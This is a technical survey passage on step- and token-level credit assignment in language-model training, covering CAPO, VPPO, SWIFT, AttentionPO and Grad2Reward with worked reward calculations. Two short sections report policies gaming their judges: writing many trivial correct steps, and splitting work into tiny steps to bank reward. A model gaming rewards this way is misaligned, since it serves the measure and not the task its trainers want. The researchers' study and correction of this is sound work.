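Unlike HSA-DPO and OPA-DPO, SCAPO mostly made descriptions more informative. On AMBER, the policy named 14% more of the objects that were present, and the proportion of named objects that were false barely changed. This implies that it also named about 12% more false objects. Even with the new labels, where the proportion fell most clearly, the total number of false objects would have risen by about 7%, against a 38% rise in true ones.

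The judge's labels contributed much of this. When Long and colleagues trained with the original MS COCO labels, which cover fewer objects, coverage measured with the new labels was only 52.0%, because the policy learned to mention the objects it was rewarded for mentioning. On a broader test that counts all kinds of facts, the untrained model gave 41.6 facts per description when asked for detail. SCAPO kept about as many, while GRPO reduced the number to 31.7.

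Long and colleagues also retested OPA-DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using annotations from Qwen3.6-27B. Their Caption Score is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of named objects that are real. On AMBER, the untrained model scored 76.5, compared with 67.8 after OPA-DPO, 77.7 after ordinary DPO and 82.8 after SCAPO. Yang and colleagues' averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B give Caption Scores of about 66 before training, 68 after fine-tuning alone and 64 after OPA-DPO, so OPA-DPO also lowered the score in the original results.

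However, the Caption Score favours coverage over accuracy. At Qwen2.5-VL-7B's starting point on AMBER, an extra point of coverage raises the score about 2.2 times as much as an extra point of accuracy. That may suit captions for a photo library, but in a description of a medical scan, a false finding could matter far more than the score reflects.

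## CAPO: a judge that marks wrong steps during reinforcement learning

Step-DPO and Mask-DPO collect the judge's verdicts before training and learn from fixed pairs. As the policy changes, it may stop making the mistakes in those pairs and start making others. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the judge mark new solutions throughout training. The policy, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, writes 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program checks the final answers. A judge with 70 or 72 billion parameters then compares each solution with a reference solution and lists the wrong steps.

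CAPO's judge lists every wrong step in a single pass, whereas Step-DPO's judge stops at the first mistake. Its instructions are to assess each step on its own, so a step shouldn't count as wrong merely because it uses an earlier wrong result. Blank lines in the solution separate the steps.

### From marked steps to token rewards

CAPO keeps GRPO's outcome reward and subtracts a penalty from the tokens in marked steps. Let $r$ be the outcome reward (1 or 0), and let $e_t$ be 1 if token $t$ belongs to a marked step and 0 otherwise. The token's reward is

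$$R_t=W_{\text{whole}}\,r-W_{\text{process}}\,e_t.$$

With an outcome weight of 2 and a process weight of 1, there are four cases:

| | Unmarked step | Marked step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +2 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −1 |

The larger outcome weight keeps every token of a right solution above every token of a wrong one. With equal weights, a marked step in a right solution and an unmarked step in a wrong one would both get 0.

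The +1 case may be rare in practice. The judge lists wrong steps only if it first decides that the solution is incorrect, so it may not mark faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Xie and colleagues cite such lucky answers as one reason for wanting finer credit.

CAPO then converts rewards into advantages:

$$A_t=\frac{R_t-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all tokens in all solutions to the same problem. GRPO's loss stays the same, except that each token now has its own advantage.

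In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the judge checks a failed solution. The problem is to find $v$ given one root of $5x^2+21x+v$, and the correct answer is 7. The solution has 13 steps, numbered from 0, and contains two real mistakes.

| Steps | Content | Judge's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Substitute the root into the equation | Not marked | 0 |
| 3 | Change $+21x$ to $-21x$ (first mistake) | Not marked | 0 |
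| 4 | Introduce the next line | Not marked | 0 |
| 5–7 | Expand the result of step 3 correctly | Wrong | −1 |
| 8 | Add fractions over 100 and 10 as if both were over 100 (second mistake) | Not marked | 0 |
| 9–11 | Simplify the result of step 8 correctly | Wrong | −1 |
| 12 | State the answer | Not marked | 0 |

The judge missed both mistakes and, despite its instructions, marked six steps that only carried them forward. One of them, step 10, contains only the words "Solving for $v$, we find:".

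Suppose that all steps are equally long and that the group contains only one other solution, which also has 13 steps, reaches the right answer and has no marks. The mean reward is then 0.77 and the standard deviation is 1.28. Tokens in the right solution get an advantage of $+0.96$, unmarked tokens in the wrong one get $-0.60$, and marked tokens get $-1.38$. GRPO would give $+1$ to the right solution and $-1$ to the wrong one. CAPO therefore reduces the penalty on unmarked steps but doesn't remove it. In this example the real mistakes are unmarked, so their penalty is reduced too.

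If the other solution had failed with the same pattern of marks, the group would have given GRPO no training signal, because both outcomes were the same. CAPO would have given unmarked tokens $+0.93$ and marked ones $-1.08$, making both real mistakes, which were unmarked, more likely. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that CAPO's extra signal on hard problems depends entirely on the judge.

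### Voting over several critiques

The judge's list of wrong steps can change from one sample to the next, so Xie and colleagues usually draw four critiques of each solution and combine them. Intersection voting marks a step only if every critique lists it. Majority voting marks a step if at least half of the critiques list it, so two out of four are enough. Union voting marks a step if any critique lists it.

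Suppose each critique catches a real error 70% of the time and wrongly marks a sound step 10% of the time, and that the four critiques are independent. The rules then give:

| Rule | Real errors marked | Sound steps marked |
|---|---|---|
| One critique | 70% | 10% |
| Intersection of four | 24% | 0.01% |
| Majority of four | 92% | 5% |
| Union of four | 99% | 34% |

Majority voting looks best here because it improves on a single critique in both columns. Real critiques come from the same model and often share mistakes, which no voting rule can remove.

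No rule was best for every model. Intersection led for Llama-3-1B, with a mathematics average of 15.7% against 14.0% for union and 13.9% for majority voting. For Qwen2.5-7B, intersection came last at 33.7%, behind union at 35.0% and majority voting at 34.8%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance, but a weaker policy may need more protection from having correct steps marked wrong.

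Xie and colleagues also varied the number of critiques for Qwen2.5-1.5B, using intersection voting. The average score on three tests outside mathematics rose from 33.2% with two critiques to 34.1% with four and 35.0% with eight. About 85% of that rise came from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 17.5% to 22.1%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the gain may come more from giving answers in a usable form than from better reasoning.

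It is also surprising that eight critiques helped at all under this rule. At the rates assumed above, eight independent critiques would unanimously mark only 6% of real errors, leaving CAPO little to learn from. Either the judge's critiques agree far more often than independent ones would, or a few reliable marks are enough to learn from.

### Results and the weak GRPO baseline

The table shows average accuracy on the mathematics tests. The third column is a control in which the same kind of judge gives one verdict on the whole solution. The CAPO columns show results with four critiques.

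| Policy | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO with a judge's overall verdict | CAPO, intersection | CAPO, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 12.5% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 15.7% | 13.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | 18.4% | 21.6% | 21.2% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29.9% | 28.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 31.2% | 31.1% | 33.7% | 34.8% |

CAPO beat both versions of GRPO for every policy. Since the judge's overall verdict added almost nothing, access to a large judge can't explain the gains by itself. However, CAPO also changed the normalisation and the reward scale. Xie and colleagues also did not try marking random steps, which would have shown how much the judge's choice of steps mattered.

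CAPO's largest average gain over GRPO on the four mathematics tests was 3.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B. Half of that gain came from one small test, the 2024 AIME, where accuracy rose from 3.6% to 10.8%, or about two more problems out of 30. The average gain on the other three tests was 2.4 points. Outside mathematics, the CAPO-trained model did no better, averaging 40.8% against GRPO's 41.0%.

GRPO left both Qwen models no better than supervised fine-tuning had, which is odd because GRPO usually helps a great deal with mathematics. Xie and colleagues had already fine-tuned these models on 860,000 worked solutions, which may have left less to gain. They then trained the 7B model with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-8}$, so each update was very small. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a rate 25 times higher, and GRPO raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 16.8% to 36.6% on a different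 set of mathematics tests.

CAPO used the same low learning rate as its baseline and still improved. One reason may be that CAPO can learn from the judge's marks in groups where every solution fails, which give GRPO no signal. The results are good evidence that CAPO learns more than GRPO under these settings, but they do not show that it would beat a well-tuned GRPO. Xie and colleagues say they trained to convergence, which only partly resolves this doubt, because progress at such a low learning rate can look flat long before the policy reaches its limit.

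### When the process penalty dominates

The balance between the two weights matters because a policy can avoid having steps marked wrong without solving the problem. When Xie and colleagues raised the process weight to 5 and left the outcome weight at 2, Qwen2.5-1.5B's solutions grew longer and its average reward per token rose, but its accuracy fell. The policy had learned to write many simple, correct steps, which is judge hacking even if every verdict is accurate.

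The normalisation helps explain this. Suppose half the tokens in a group belong to correct solutions with no marked tokens, and the other half belong to wrong solutions in which half the tokens are marked. An unmarked token in a wrong solution has a reward of 0. With a process weight of 1, the mean reward is 0.75, so that token is below average. With a process weight of 5, the mean is −0.25, so the same token is above average, and training encourages easy, correct steps even in solutions that fail.

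| Process weight (outcome weight 2) | Average of three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.3% |
| 1 | 30.2% |
| 2 | 29.5% |
| 5 | 26.2% |

Only the highest weight was clearly harmful. With the standard weights, CAPO's solutions for Qwen2.5-7B were also longer than GRPO's, but accuracy rose with length, which Xie and colleagues interpret as useful exploration.

### How much the judge matters

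CAPO seems to work with more than one large judge, but the experiments don't establish Xie and colleagues' broader claim that it is robust to the choice of judge. It worked with both Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but each judge marked only policies from its own model family. Because no policy was trained under both judges, the results don't separate the effect of the judge from that of the policy. Both judges were also at least ten times the size of their policies, and no experiment used a weak judge.

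Another experiment removed the reference solution from the judge's prompt. Scores fell by 0.7 points in mathematics and by only 0.1 across all tests, even though Xie and colleagues consider the reference critical to the judge's reliability. The large judge may have been able to solve most of these problems without the reference. Alternatively, it may have located errors less accurately, but the policy's performance may have depended little on that accuracy. Measuring the accuracy of the marks with and without the reference would distinguish these explanations.

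### VPPO: rewarding the correct prefix

Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, needs the judge to find only the first wrong step of a failed solution, and rewards the steps before it. They use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model specialised in mathematics, and treat the first step it scores below 0.8 as the first error. This judge is no larger than their 8B policy, so its advantage comes from specialised training.

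VPPO gives tokens in a right solution a value of 1, tokens before the first error in a wrong solution $\alpha=0.5$, and the remaining tokens 0. It averages these values within each solution, then averages the results across the group and subtracts that group mean from each token's value. Suppose one of four solutions is right and the other three go wrong a third of the way through. The group mean is $(1+3\times0.5/3)/4=0.375$. The advantages are then $+0.625$ for tokens in the right solution, $+0.125$ for tokens in the correct prefixes and $-0.375$ for tokens from the first error onward.

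If instead three solutions are right and one is wrong, the mean rises to 0.79 and the correct prefix gets an advantage of $-0.29$. Liu and colleagues set such negative prefix advantages to zero for Qwen3-4B, which was already instruction-tuned. They kept them for the two base models, where keeping them worked better.

Unlike CAPO, VPPO does not divide by the standard deviation. When solutions in a group have nearly equal averages, that division can turn small differences into very large advantages. The table shows average accuracy over eight mathematics tests and includes a version of GRPO without the division.

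| Policy | Before | GRPO | GRPO without division | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 44.8% |

VPPO beat the closer baseline by 1.0 to 1.5 points. These gains are smaller than CAPO's best, but GRPO was working properly in this comparison. For the 8B model, about three quarters of the lead came from one competition set, HMMT February 2025.

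Two other baselines combined step information into one reward for the whole solution. The first mixed in the average step score and did worse than GRPO for all three policies. The second based a failed solution's reward on the share of steps before its first error, and did worse than GRPO for both base models. The second baseline was a poor test of whether credit should stay with individual steps, because with the settings Liu and colleagues list, a failed solution's reward never exceeds about 0.00005. In any group with a success, the method is therefore practically GRPO.

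The judge found the exact first error in 63.2% of 1,700 labelled wrong solutions. It named an earlier step in 25.0%, a later one in 7.3%, and no step in 4.5%. Liu and colleagues treat only the late verdicts as harmful, because they reward a real error. An early verdict shortens the rewarded prefix, but it also exposes some correct steps to the penalty. In Step-DPO, however, early verdicts can do more harm than late ones.

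VPPO's policy also learned to exploit the step format by splitting its work into many tiny steps, so that it could place more text before the first error and collect more reward. On one algebra problem it wrote 26 steps, while a later version wrote 4. The fix was to give no reward to the last part of the correct prefix, over a length equal to the prompt's. This raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 34.4% to 35.4%, so it accounts for much of VPPO's lead over GRPO.

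Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to reward prefixes. In a problem with $H$ steps, two options at each, and only one correct path, a policy that starts by guessing finds the whole path with probability $2^{-H}$, or about once in a million attempts for 20 steps. With outcome rewards alone, the expected number of samples needed grows at least as fast as $2^H/H$. If a judge makes no mistakes and rewards each correct prefix, the policy can learn one step at a time, and the number grows roughly in proportion to $H$.

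Some errors can be located without a judge. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) look for intermediate answers that a policy states before it continues reasoning, and compare each one with the known answer. Text generally gets positive credit if it leads to a right answer and negative credit if it leads to a wrong one. Adding this method to GRPO raised average mathematics accuracy by 0.5, 1.5 and 4.1 points for three models. The method can show that a policy abandoned a correct answer, but it can't find the faulty step in a solution that states only one answer.

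### Step credit for agents and traffic lights

Agents have more to gain from step credit because all the attempts in a group often fail. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In the first round of training, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. Their judge is a general model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each attempt, it estimates the probability that each step made progress. They standardise these estimates and add them to GRPO's advantages.

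Success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% in ALFWorld's familiar rooms and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop, far larger gains than in mathematics. The gains shrank to 5.5 and 2.1 points when Fan and colleagues added the judge to GraphGPO, which already assigns credit to steps by comparing attempts that reach the same situation.

A problem similar to CAPO's verbosity arose in WebShop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge scored purchases low and searches high. Comparing all steps with one another would have taught the agent to keep searching and buy less. Fan and colleagues therefore compared purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches, and relied on the outcome reward to teach the agent when to search and when to buy.

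*ProcessLight* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) further limits what the stronger model decides. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to control traffic lights by reasoning through fixed steps, such as local demand and congestion further along the road. Each step includes claims that a program can check, such as that one queue is longer than another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, writes reference claims for every step before reinforcement learning begins. A step's score is −1 if the traffic data contradict any of its claims, and otherwise the share of reference claims that it matches.

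The larger model never reads the policy's answers during this training, so the policy can't learn to influence it. But a true and useful claim gets no reward if it is missing from the reference list. The full method also gives more of the outcome credit to influential steps, which Zhao, Zhou and colleagues identify by deleting each step and measuring how much the probabilities of the final action change. The table shows average travel times in simulations of two Chinese cities; lower times are better.

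| Training | Jinan | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised warm-up only | 321.2 s | 352.1 s |
| With outcome rewards | 305.7 s | 334.3 s |
| With step rewards | 293.6 s | 321.5 s |
| Full method | 289.3 s | 315.0 s |

Step rewards cut travel times by about 12 seconds in each city compared with outcome rewards alone. The further gain from the full method is less certain, because in a separate comparison Zhao, Zhou and colleagues report 345.6 seconds for the warm-up alone in Hangzhou, which differs from the figure here by as much as the full method gained there. The approach also needs traffic data to check the claims against and steps that people define in advance, and so far it covers only standard four-way junctions.

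## Token weights taken from a model's probabilities, attention and gradients

A judge that describes errors in words gives one verdict for a whole step or sentence, and someone has to decide how much weight to give it in the loss. Another approach skips the critique and computes a weight for every token from the judging model's token probabilities, its attention (how much it draws on each token when producing its verdict), or the gradient of the verdict. All three are easy to turn into numbers, but they measure what the model expected or what influenced it, and a token can be surprising or influential without being wrong.

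### Probability weights and self-play

In *Token-Level Self-Play with Importance-Aware Guidance for Large Language Models*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2025) take token weights from a stronger teacher. Their method, SWIFT, builds on self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs only prompts with good answers. In each round, the policy generates answers to the prompts, and DPO treats the dataset's answers as chosen and the policy's as rejected. The trained policy then becomes the reference model for the next round, as in the version of SPIN described in *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on a training toolkit.

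The pairs become less informative as the policy improves. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), successive rounds raised the MT-Bench score by 0.52, 0.19 and 0.13. Rejected answers in later rounds contain more good tokens, and SPIN penalises these along with the bad ones. SWIFT uses the teacher's weights to treat good and bad tokens differently.

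A formula for turning probabilities into weights comes from Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*. They compare a model $\pi^+$ that leans towards good responses with a model $\pi^-$ that leans towards bad ones:

$$w_t=k\,e^{\mu\,\operatorname{clamp}(d_t,L,U)},\qquad d_t=\log\pi^+(y_t\mid c_t)-\log\pi^-(y_t\mid c_t).$$

Here $c_t$ is the prompt and the response up to token $t$. The clamp keeps the log-ratio $d_t$ between $L$ and $U$, and $k$ and $\mu$ are constants. They make $\mu$ positive in chosen responses and negative in rejected ones, so training concentrates on the best tokens of the former and the worst tokens of the latter. Suppose a rejected answer says that the Moon orbits the Earth every 40 days, with $k=1$, $\mu=-1$ and a clamp from −1 to 1:

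| Token | Probability under $\pi^+$ | Probability under $\pi^-$ | Log-ratio | After the clamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orbits | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| every | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.20 | −3.00 | −1 | 2.72 |

The false number gets the most weight, but training still penalises the correct words because an exponential weight is never zero. Liu, Bai and colleagues obtained the two models in three ways. They prompted one model for good and bad behaviour, fine-tuned separate models on chosen and rejected responses, and ran DPO once normally and once with the labels swapped. The DPO pair worked best, and none of the three methods requires a stronger model.

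*CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with SWIFT, adapts these weights to a larger teacher with a different token vocabulary. It matches tokens by the characters they cover. If the teacher splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" while the student (the policy) splits it into "unh" and "appy", the smallest matching span is the whole word. CTPD combines the teacher's weights for its two tokens into one weight for the span and applies it to the student's tokens. This removes one obstacle to using a stronger model's probabilities, but the method still requires access to them.

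### Better credit or a copied teacher

SWIFT can also be used for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. Le and colleagues report that it beats conventional distillation. They stress that it uses the teacher to weight tokens and "not for logits matching", so the student doesn't learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The result suggests that a student can benefit from a teacher without imitating its whole distribution, but it doesn't establish that the weights identify errors.

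In a weighted DPO loss with positive weights, the preference label determines whether training raises or lowers a token's probability, and the teacher affects only how strongly. The responses come from the dataset and the policy. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that SPIN is a form of imitation learning whose performance is limited by the dataset it imitates. To that extent, SWIFT uses the teacher to assign credit rather than copying it.

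Token weights can also reflect the teacher's stylistic preferences. If the policy writes "utilise" and the teacher gives "use" a much higher probability, a probability-based weight can penalise "utilise" as heavily as a false date. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) documents this problem in ordinary distillation, where the log-ratio between teacher and student determines how strongly training raises or lowers each token's probability. Differences in wording and formatting received large coefficients even where the student expressed the same mathematical idea.

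Comparing two versions of the same teacher can reduce this effect. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) rewards each token by the log-ratio of the probabilities it gets from a DPO-trained teacher and from that teacher's reference model. Tendencies that the two versions share should largely cancel, leaving what preference training changed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the policy as its own teacher, showing it feedback on its answer and measuring how its token probabilities change.

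CTPD more explicitly combines assigning credit with copying the teacher, because it also uses the teacher as DPO's reference model. The best policy under the formula behind DPO is then the teacher's distribution adjusted for reward. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the reference model affects the gradient only by changing how much each pair counts. The pull towards the teacher may therefore be weaker in practice.

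Shuffling the weights within each response, while keeping the data, loss and teacher the same, would directly test SWIFT's explanation. If the gains remained, they couldn't come from the teacher's choice of tokens. Other recent methods build a check into training. *VASPO* (2026) creates a teacher by giving the policy privileged information. It uses the ratio between the teacher's and the policy's probabilities, clipped to stay near 1, as a weight, but only for tokens that the outcome-based update already encourages. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) takes a temporary step towards the teacher, samples new responses, and estimates which tokens' teacher signals helped to raise the reward. It then discards that step and repeats the update with adjusted weights. This measures whether following the teacher is useful, but requires an extra update and an extra batch of responses in every iteration.

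### TwDPO and AttentionPO

*Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses attention instead of probabilities. Its method, AttentionPO, prompts the judge to choose the better of two responses, "A" or "B". It then measures the attention from the verdict token to each response token in the model's last layer, averaged over the attention heads (parallel units that each compute their own attention). It repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the results. The judge is the policy's own starting model. The loss doesn't use the judge's verdict, because the dataset already supplies the preference label.

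Language models often pay heavy attention to the first token whatever it contains, a pattern known as an attention sink. AttentionPO therefore resets the first token's weight to the average. It then scales the weights $a_t$ to add up to 1 within each response. The token-weighted DPO (TwDPO) loss is the general weighted loss with $w_t=|y|a_t$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. This makes the average weight 1, as in DPO.

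To derive this loss, Huang and colleagues define a weighted log-probability for the whole response,

$$\log\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t w_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and define $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the same way. They then maximise the expected value of $r(x,y)-\beta\log(\tilde\pi/\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Treating this like DPO's original objective gives

$$\tilde\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad r(x,y)=\beta\sum_t w_t\rho^*_t+\beta\log Z(x),$$

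where $\rho^*_t$ is the log-ratio of token $t$ under the resulting policy $\pi^*$. There is one $Z(x)$ per prompt, so it cancels as it does in DPO, whereas TGDPO had to drop a remainder at this point.

TwDPO approximates earlier. The expectation is over responses sampled from $\pi$, not $\tilde\pi$, so the formula for $\tilde\pi^*$ isn't the exact optimum, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. The cancellation also assumes that each response has fixed weights, but attention to a response depends on the other response in the prompt.

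The AttentionPO paper proves a bound on the distance between the approximate and true optima. The bound shrinks to zero as the weights become uniform, but AttentionPO's weights are far from uniform. For the weaker of the paper's two main models, the largest weight in a chosen response averaged 0.124 and the average response had 269 tokens, so the heaviest token counts about 33 times as much as it would in DPO. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For responses of that length, this happens only if training changes every token's log-probability by less than about 0.00003. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the weights in the experiments.

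The two models were Llama-3-8B-Base-SFT, which had only supervised fine-tuning, and the more capable Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each policy trained on about 60,000 pairs. Huang and colleagues also trained each policy with the other model's attention:

| Policy and training | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted win rate | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-SFT, before training | 9.2% | 5.47 | 9.9% |
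| DPO | 22.9% | 6.54 | 38.5% |
| AttentionPO, own attention | 21.6% | 6.52 | 49.7% |
| AttentionPO, Instruct's attention | 27.0% | 6.44 | 58.2% |
| Instruct, before training | 33.6% | 6.78 | 37.6% |
| DPO | 49.0% | 6.73 | 54.0% |
| AttentionPO, own attention | 60.8% | 7.19 | 52.1% |
| AttentionPO, Base-SFT's attention | 48.5% | 6.99 | 45.7% |

With token weights from its own attention, each policy clearly beat DPO on one of the two win rates and did slightly worse on the other. The weights may not explain the whole difference, because the DPO models came from an earlier study, while Huang and colleagues tuned $\beta$ for AttentionPO and selected the best checkpoint. SimPO, a variant of DPO without token weights, reached 32.3% on AlpacaEval with the Base-SFT policy, higher than either version of AttentionPO.

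Swapping the judges gives better evidence for the value of a stronger judge than Cao and colleagues' comparison, in which the policy changed along with the critic. Here the policy and its preference pairs stay the same. Using the stronger model's attention raised the Base-SFT policy's win rates by 5.4 and 8.5 points, and using the weaker model's attention lowered the Instruct policy's by 12.2 and 6.4 points. Attention doesn't pass on the judge's words or token probabilities, so these changes can't come from copying its text. However, the evidence covers only two models of the same size and family, and the Instruct model may also have been better at processing its training pairs because it had generated them.

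### Grad2Reward

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, work on open-ended tasks such as medical advice, where a rubric lists criteria and the points for meeting each one. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting policy, answers "True" or "False" for each criterion. If $z$ is that verdict, $c$ the criterion and $e_t$ the embedding of token $t$ (the list of numbers that represents it inside the judge), the method computes

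$$g_t=\nabla_{e_t}\log p(z\mid x,y,c),\qquad b_t=g_t^\top e_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}},\qquad r_t=\alpha_t\,r.$$

The gradient $g_t$ shows how small changes to the embedding would affect the verdict's log-probability. Multiplying it by the embedding gives an estimate of how much that log-probability would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero. The softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the shares are. Each token receives its share of the criterion's points $r$.

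Suppose the criterion is "advises taking the tablets with food", worth one point, and the response is "Take with food." The judge answers "True". With two-number embeddings and $\tau=1$, the calculation might be:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Score $b_t$ | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| with | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
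| food | (1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| . | (2, 1) | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

For "food", the score is $1\times0.5+2\times0.5=1.5$, and its share is $e^{1.5}/(e^{0.1}+e^{0.5}+e^{1.5}+e^{-0.3})=0.56$. The full stop counted slightly against the verdict but still gets a positive reward, because softmax shares are always positive.

The last column shows the return, a token's own reward plus all later rewards, which Zhang and colleagues standardise across the group as in GRPO, so "Take" gets more credit than "food". This is normal in reinforcement learning, because early tokens make later ones possible, but it blurs the gradient's information about where the credit belongs. If the group's only other response also has four tokens and fails the criterion, the advantages in the successful response are $+1.65$, $+1.31$, $+0.81$ and $-0.57$, and all four tokens in the failed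 response get $-0.80$.

The failed response receives a uniform penalty because the algorithm computes token rewards only for criteria judged "True". Grad2Reward therefore mostly locates the tokens that earned points, rather than those that caused failures. The exception is a criterion with negative points, such as one for inaccurate information. In that case, "True" means that the response has the fault, and the most influential tokens receive the largest penalties.

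Grad2Reward beat GRPO by 0.4 to 5.4 points in every comparison, across three policies, four tests and two graders. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Two rows replace the score $b_t$ with the size of the gradient, measured in two ways, and the last row uses a judge with 30 billion parameters.

| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
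| GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Gradient size, L1 norm | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Gradient size, L2 norm | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Grad2Reward, own judge | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Grad2Reward, 30B judge | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 |

A judge about 20 times larger added only 0.7 points on average, a much smaller effect than in AttentionPO. The rubric may explain the difference, because it specifies exactly what to look for and a small model can often check that, whereas AttentionPO's judge has to determine on its own what makes one response better.

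### Whether influential tokens are the faulty ones

In the Step-DPO example about remainders, the policy wrote 30 instead of 15 in step 4 and gave 6 as the answer. A judge with the correct answer can reject the solution from the 6 alone. The 6 would then dominate the attention and gradients, although it follows correctly from the 30.

AttentionPO's own statistics point to a similar gap. For the Instruct model, "(Note", "Yes", "No" and the beginnings of "doesn't" and "wouldn't" were among the ten most heavily weighted tokens in both chosen and rejected responses. Such words often carry the substance of an answer, but "Yes" is a mistake only if the answer should have been no. Attention has no sign, so it can't make that distinction, and the preference label makes it only for the response as a whole. (Short answers also inflate these averages, since a token in a two-word response gets a large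 share of the total.)

Restoring the attention sink gave the first token about 8% of the weight in each response, although Huang and colleagues had found that first tokens rarely matter. The Instruct policy's AlpacaEval win rate stayed at about 61% and its Arena-Hard win rate fell by only 0.4 points, but its MT-Bench score dropped from 7.19 to 6.93. The policy can apparently still perform well when some of the weight is badly misplaced. Huang and colleagues don't claim that attention explains the verdict, and they cite research showing that a model's attention patterns can change without changing its predictions.

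The most useful evidence on gradients is the comparison with the two norms. Against GRPO's actual results, each norm won on two tests and lost on two. Their averages, 41.3 and 41.9, were close to GRPO's 41.7, while Grad2Reward averaged 44.6. Zhang and colleagues say that both norms clearly beat GRPO, but the row labelled GRPO in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Influence alone was therefore no better than uniform credit. Since the rest of the procedure was the same, Grad2Reward's improvement came from taking the direction of the influence into account.

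*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also weights tokens in DPO by gradients, combined with a fixed bell-shaped curve over token positions, and reports better results than DPO. When Huang and colleagues trained models with this method on their own data, the models barely improved. The Instruct policy's Arena-Hard win rate was 38.7%, compared with 54.0% for DPO. Huang and colleagues tried several settings but couldn't explain the failure.

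Token weights can accurately show what satisfied the judge, but what satisfied the judge may not be true. Zhang and colleagues present a trained policy's advice on malaria tablets as accurate. The advice states that chloroquine doesn't work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, one of the two parasites it names, and later that chloroquine is effective against most strains of malaria. A criterion about distinguishing the parasites could reward that answer despite the contradiction. Neither group compared its weights with human-labelled errors, which would be the simplest way to test whether the weights locate faults.

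### Access and cost

The three kinds of weight require increasing access to the judge:

| Source of credit | Access to the judge | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Written verdict, as in CAPO | Text only | Writing one or more critiques per response |
| Probabilities, as in TIS-DPO | Probability of every response token | A pass through each of the two models, plus any training to create them |
| Attention, as in AttentionPO | Internal activations | Two forward passes per pair |
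| Gradients, as in Grad2Reward | Full weights | A backward pass for each criterion met |

Companies that sell access to closed models usually return text and at most a few token probabilities, so using attention or gradients limits the choice of judge to models with downloadable weights. AttentionPO needs little compute because it can calculate its weights once, before training, whereas Grad2Reward must judge new responses throughout training. Grad2Reward could need up to 80 backward passes for a prompt with eight responses and ten criteria, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as needing a single pass. However, it matched GRPO's best scores on two medical tests in a little over half as many training steps.

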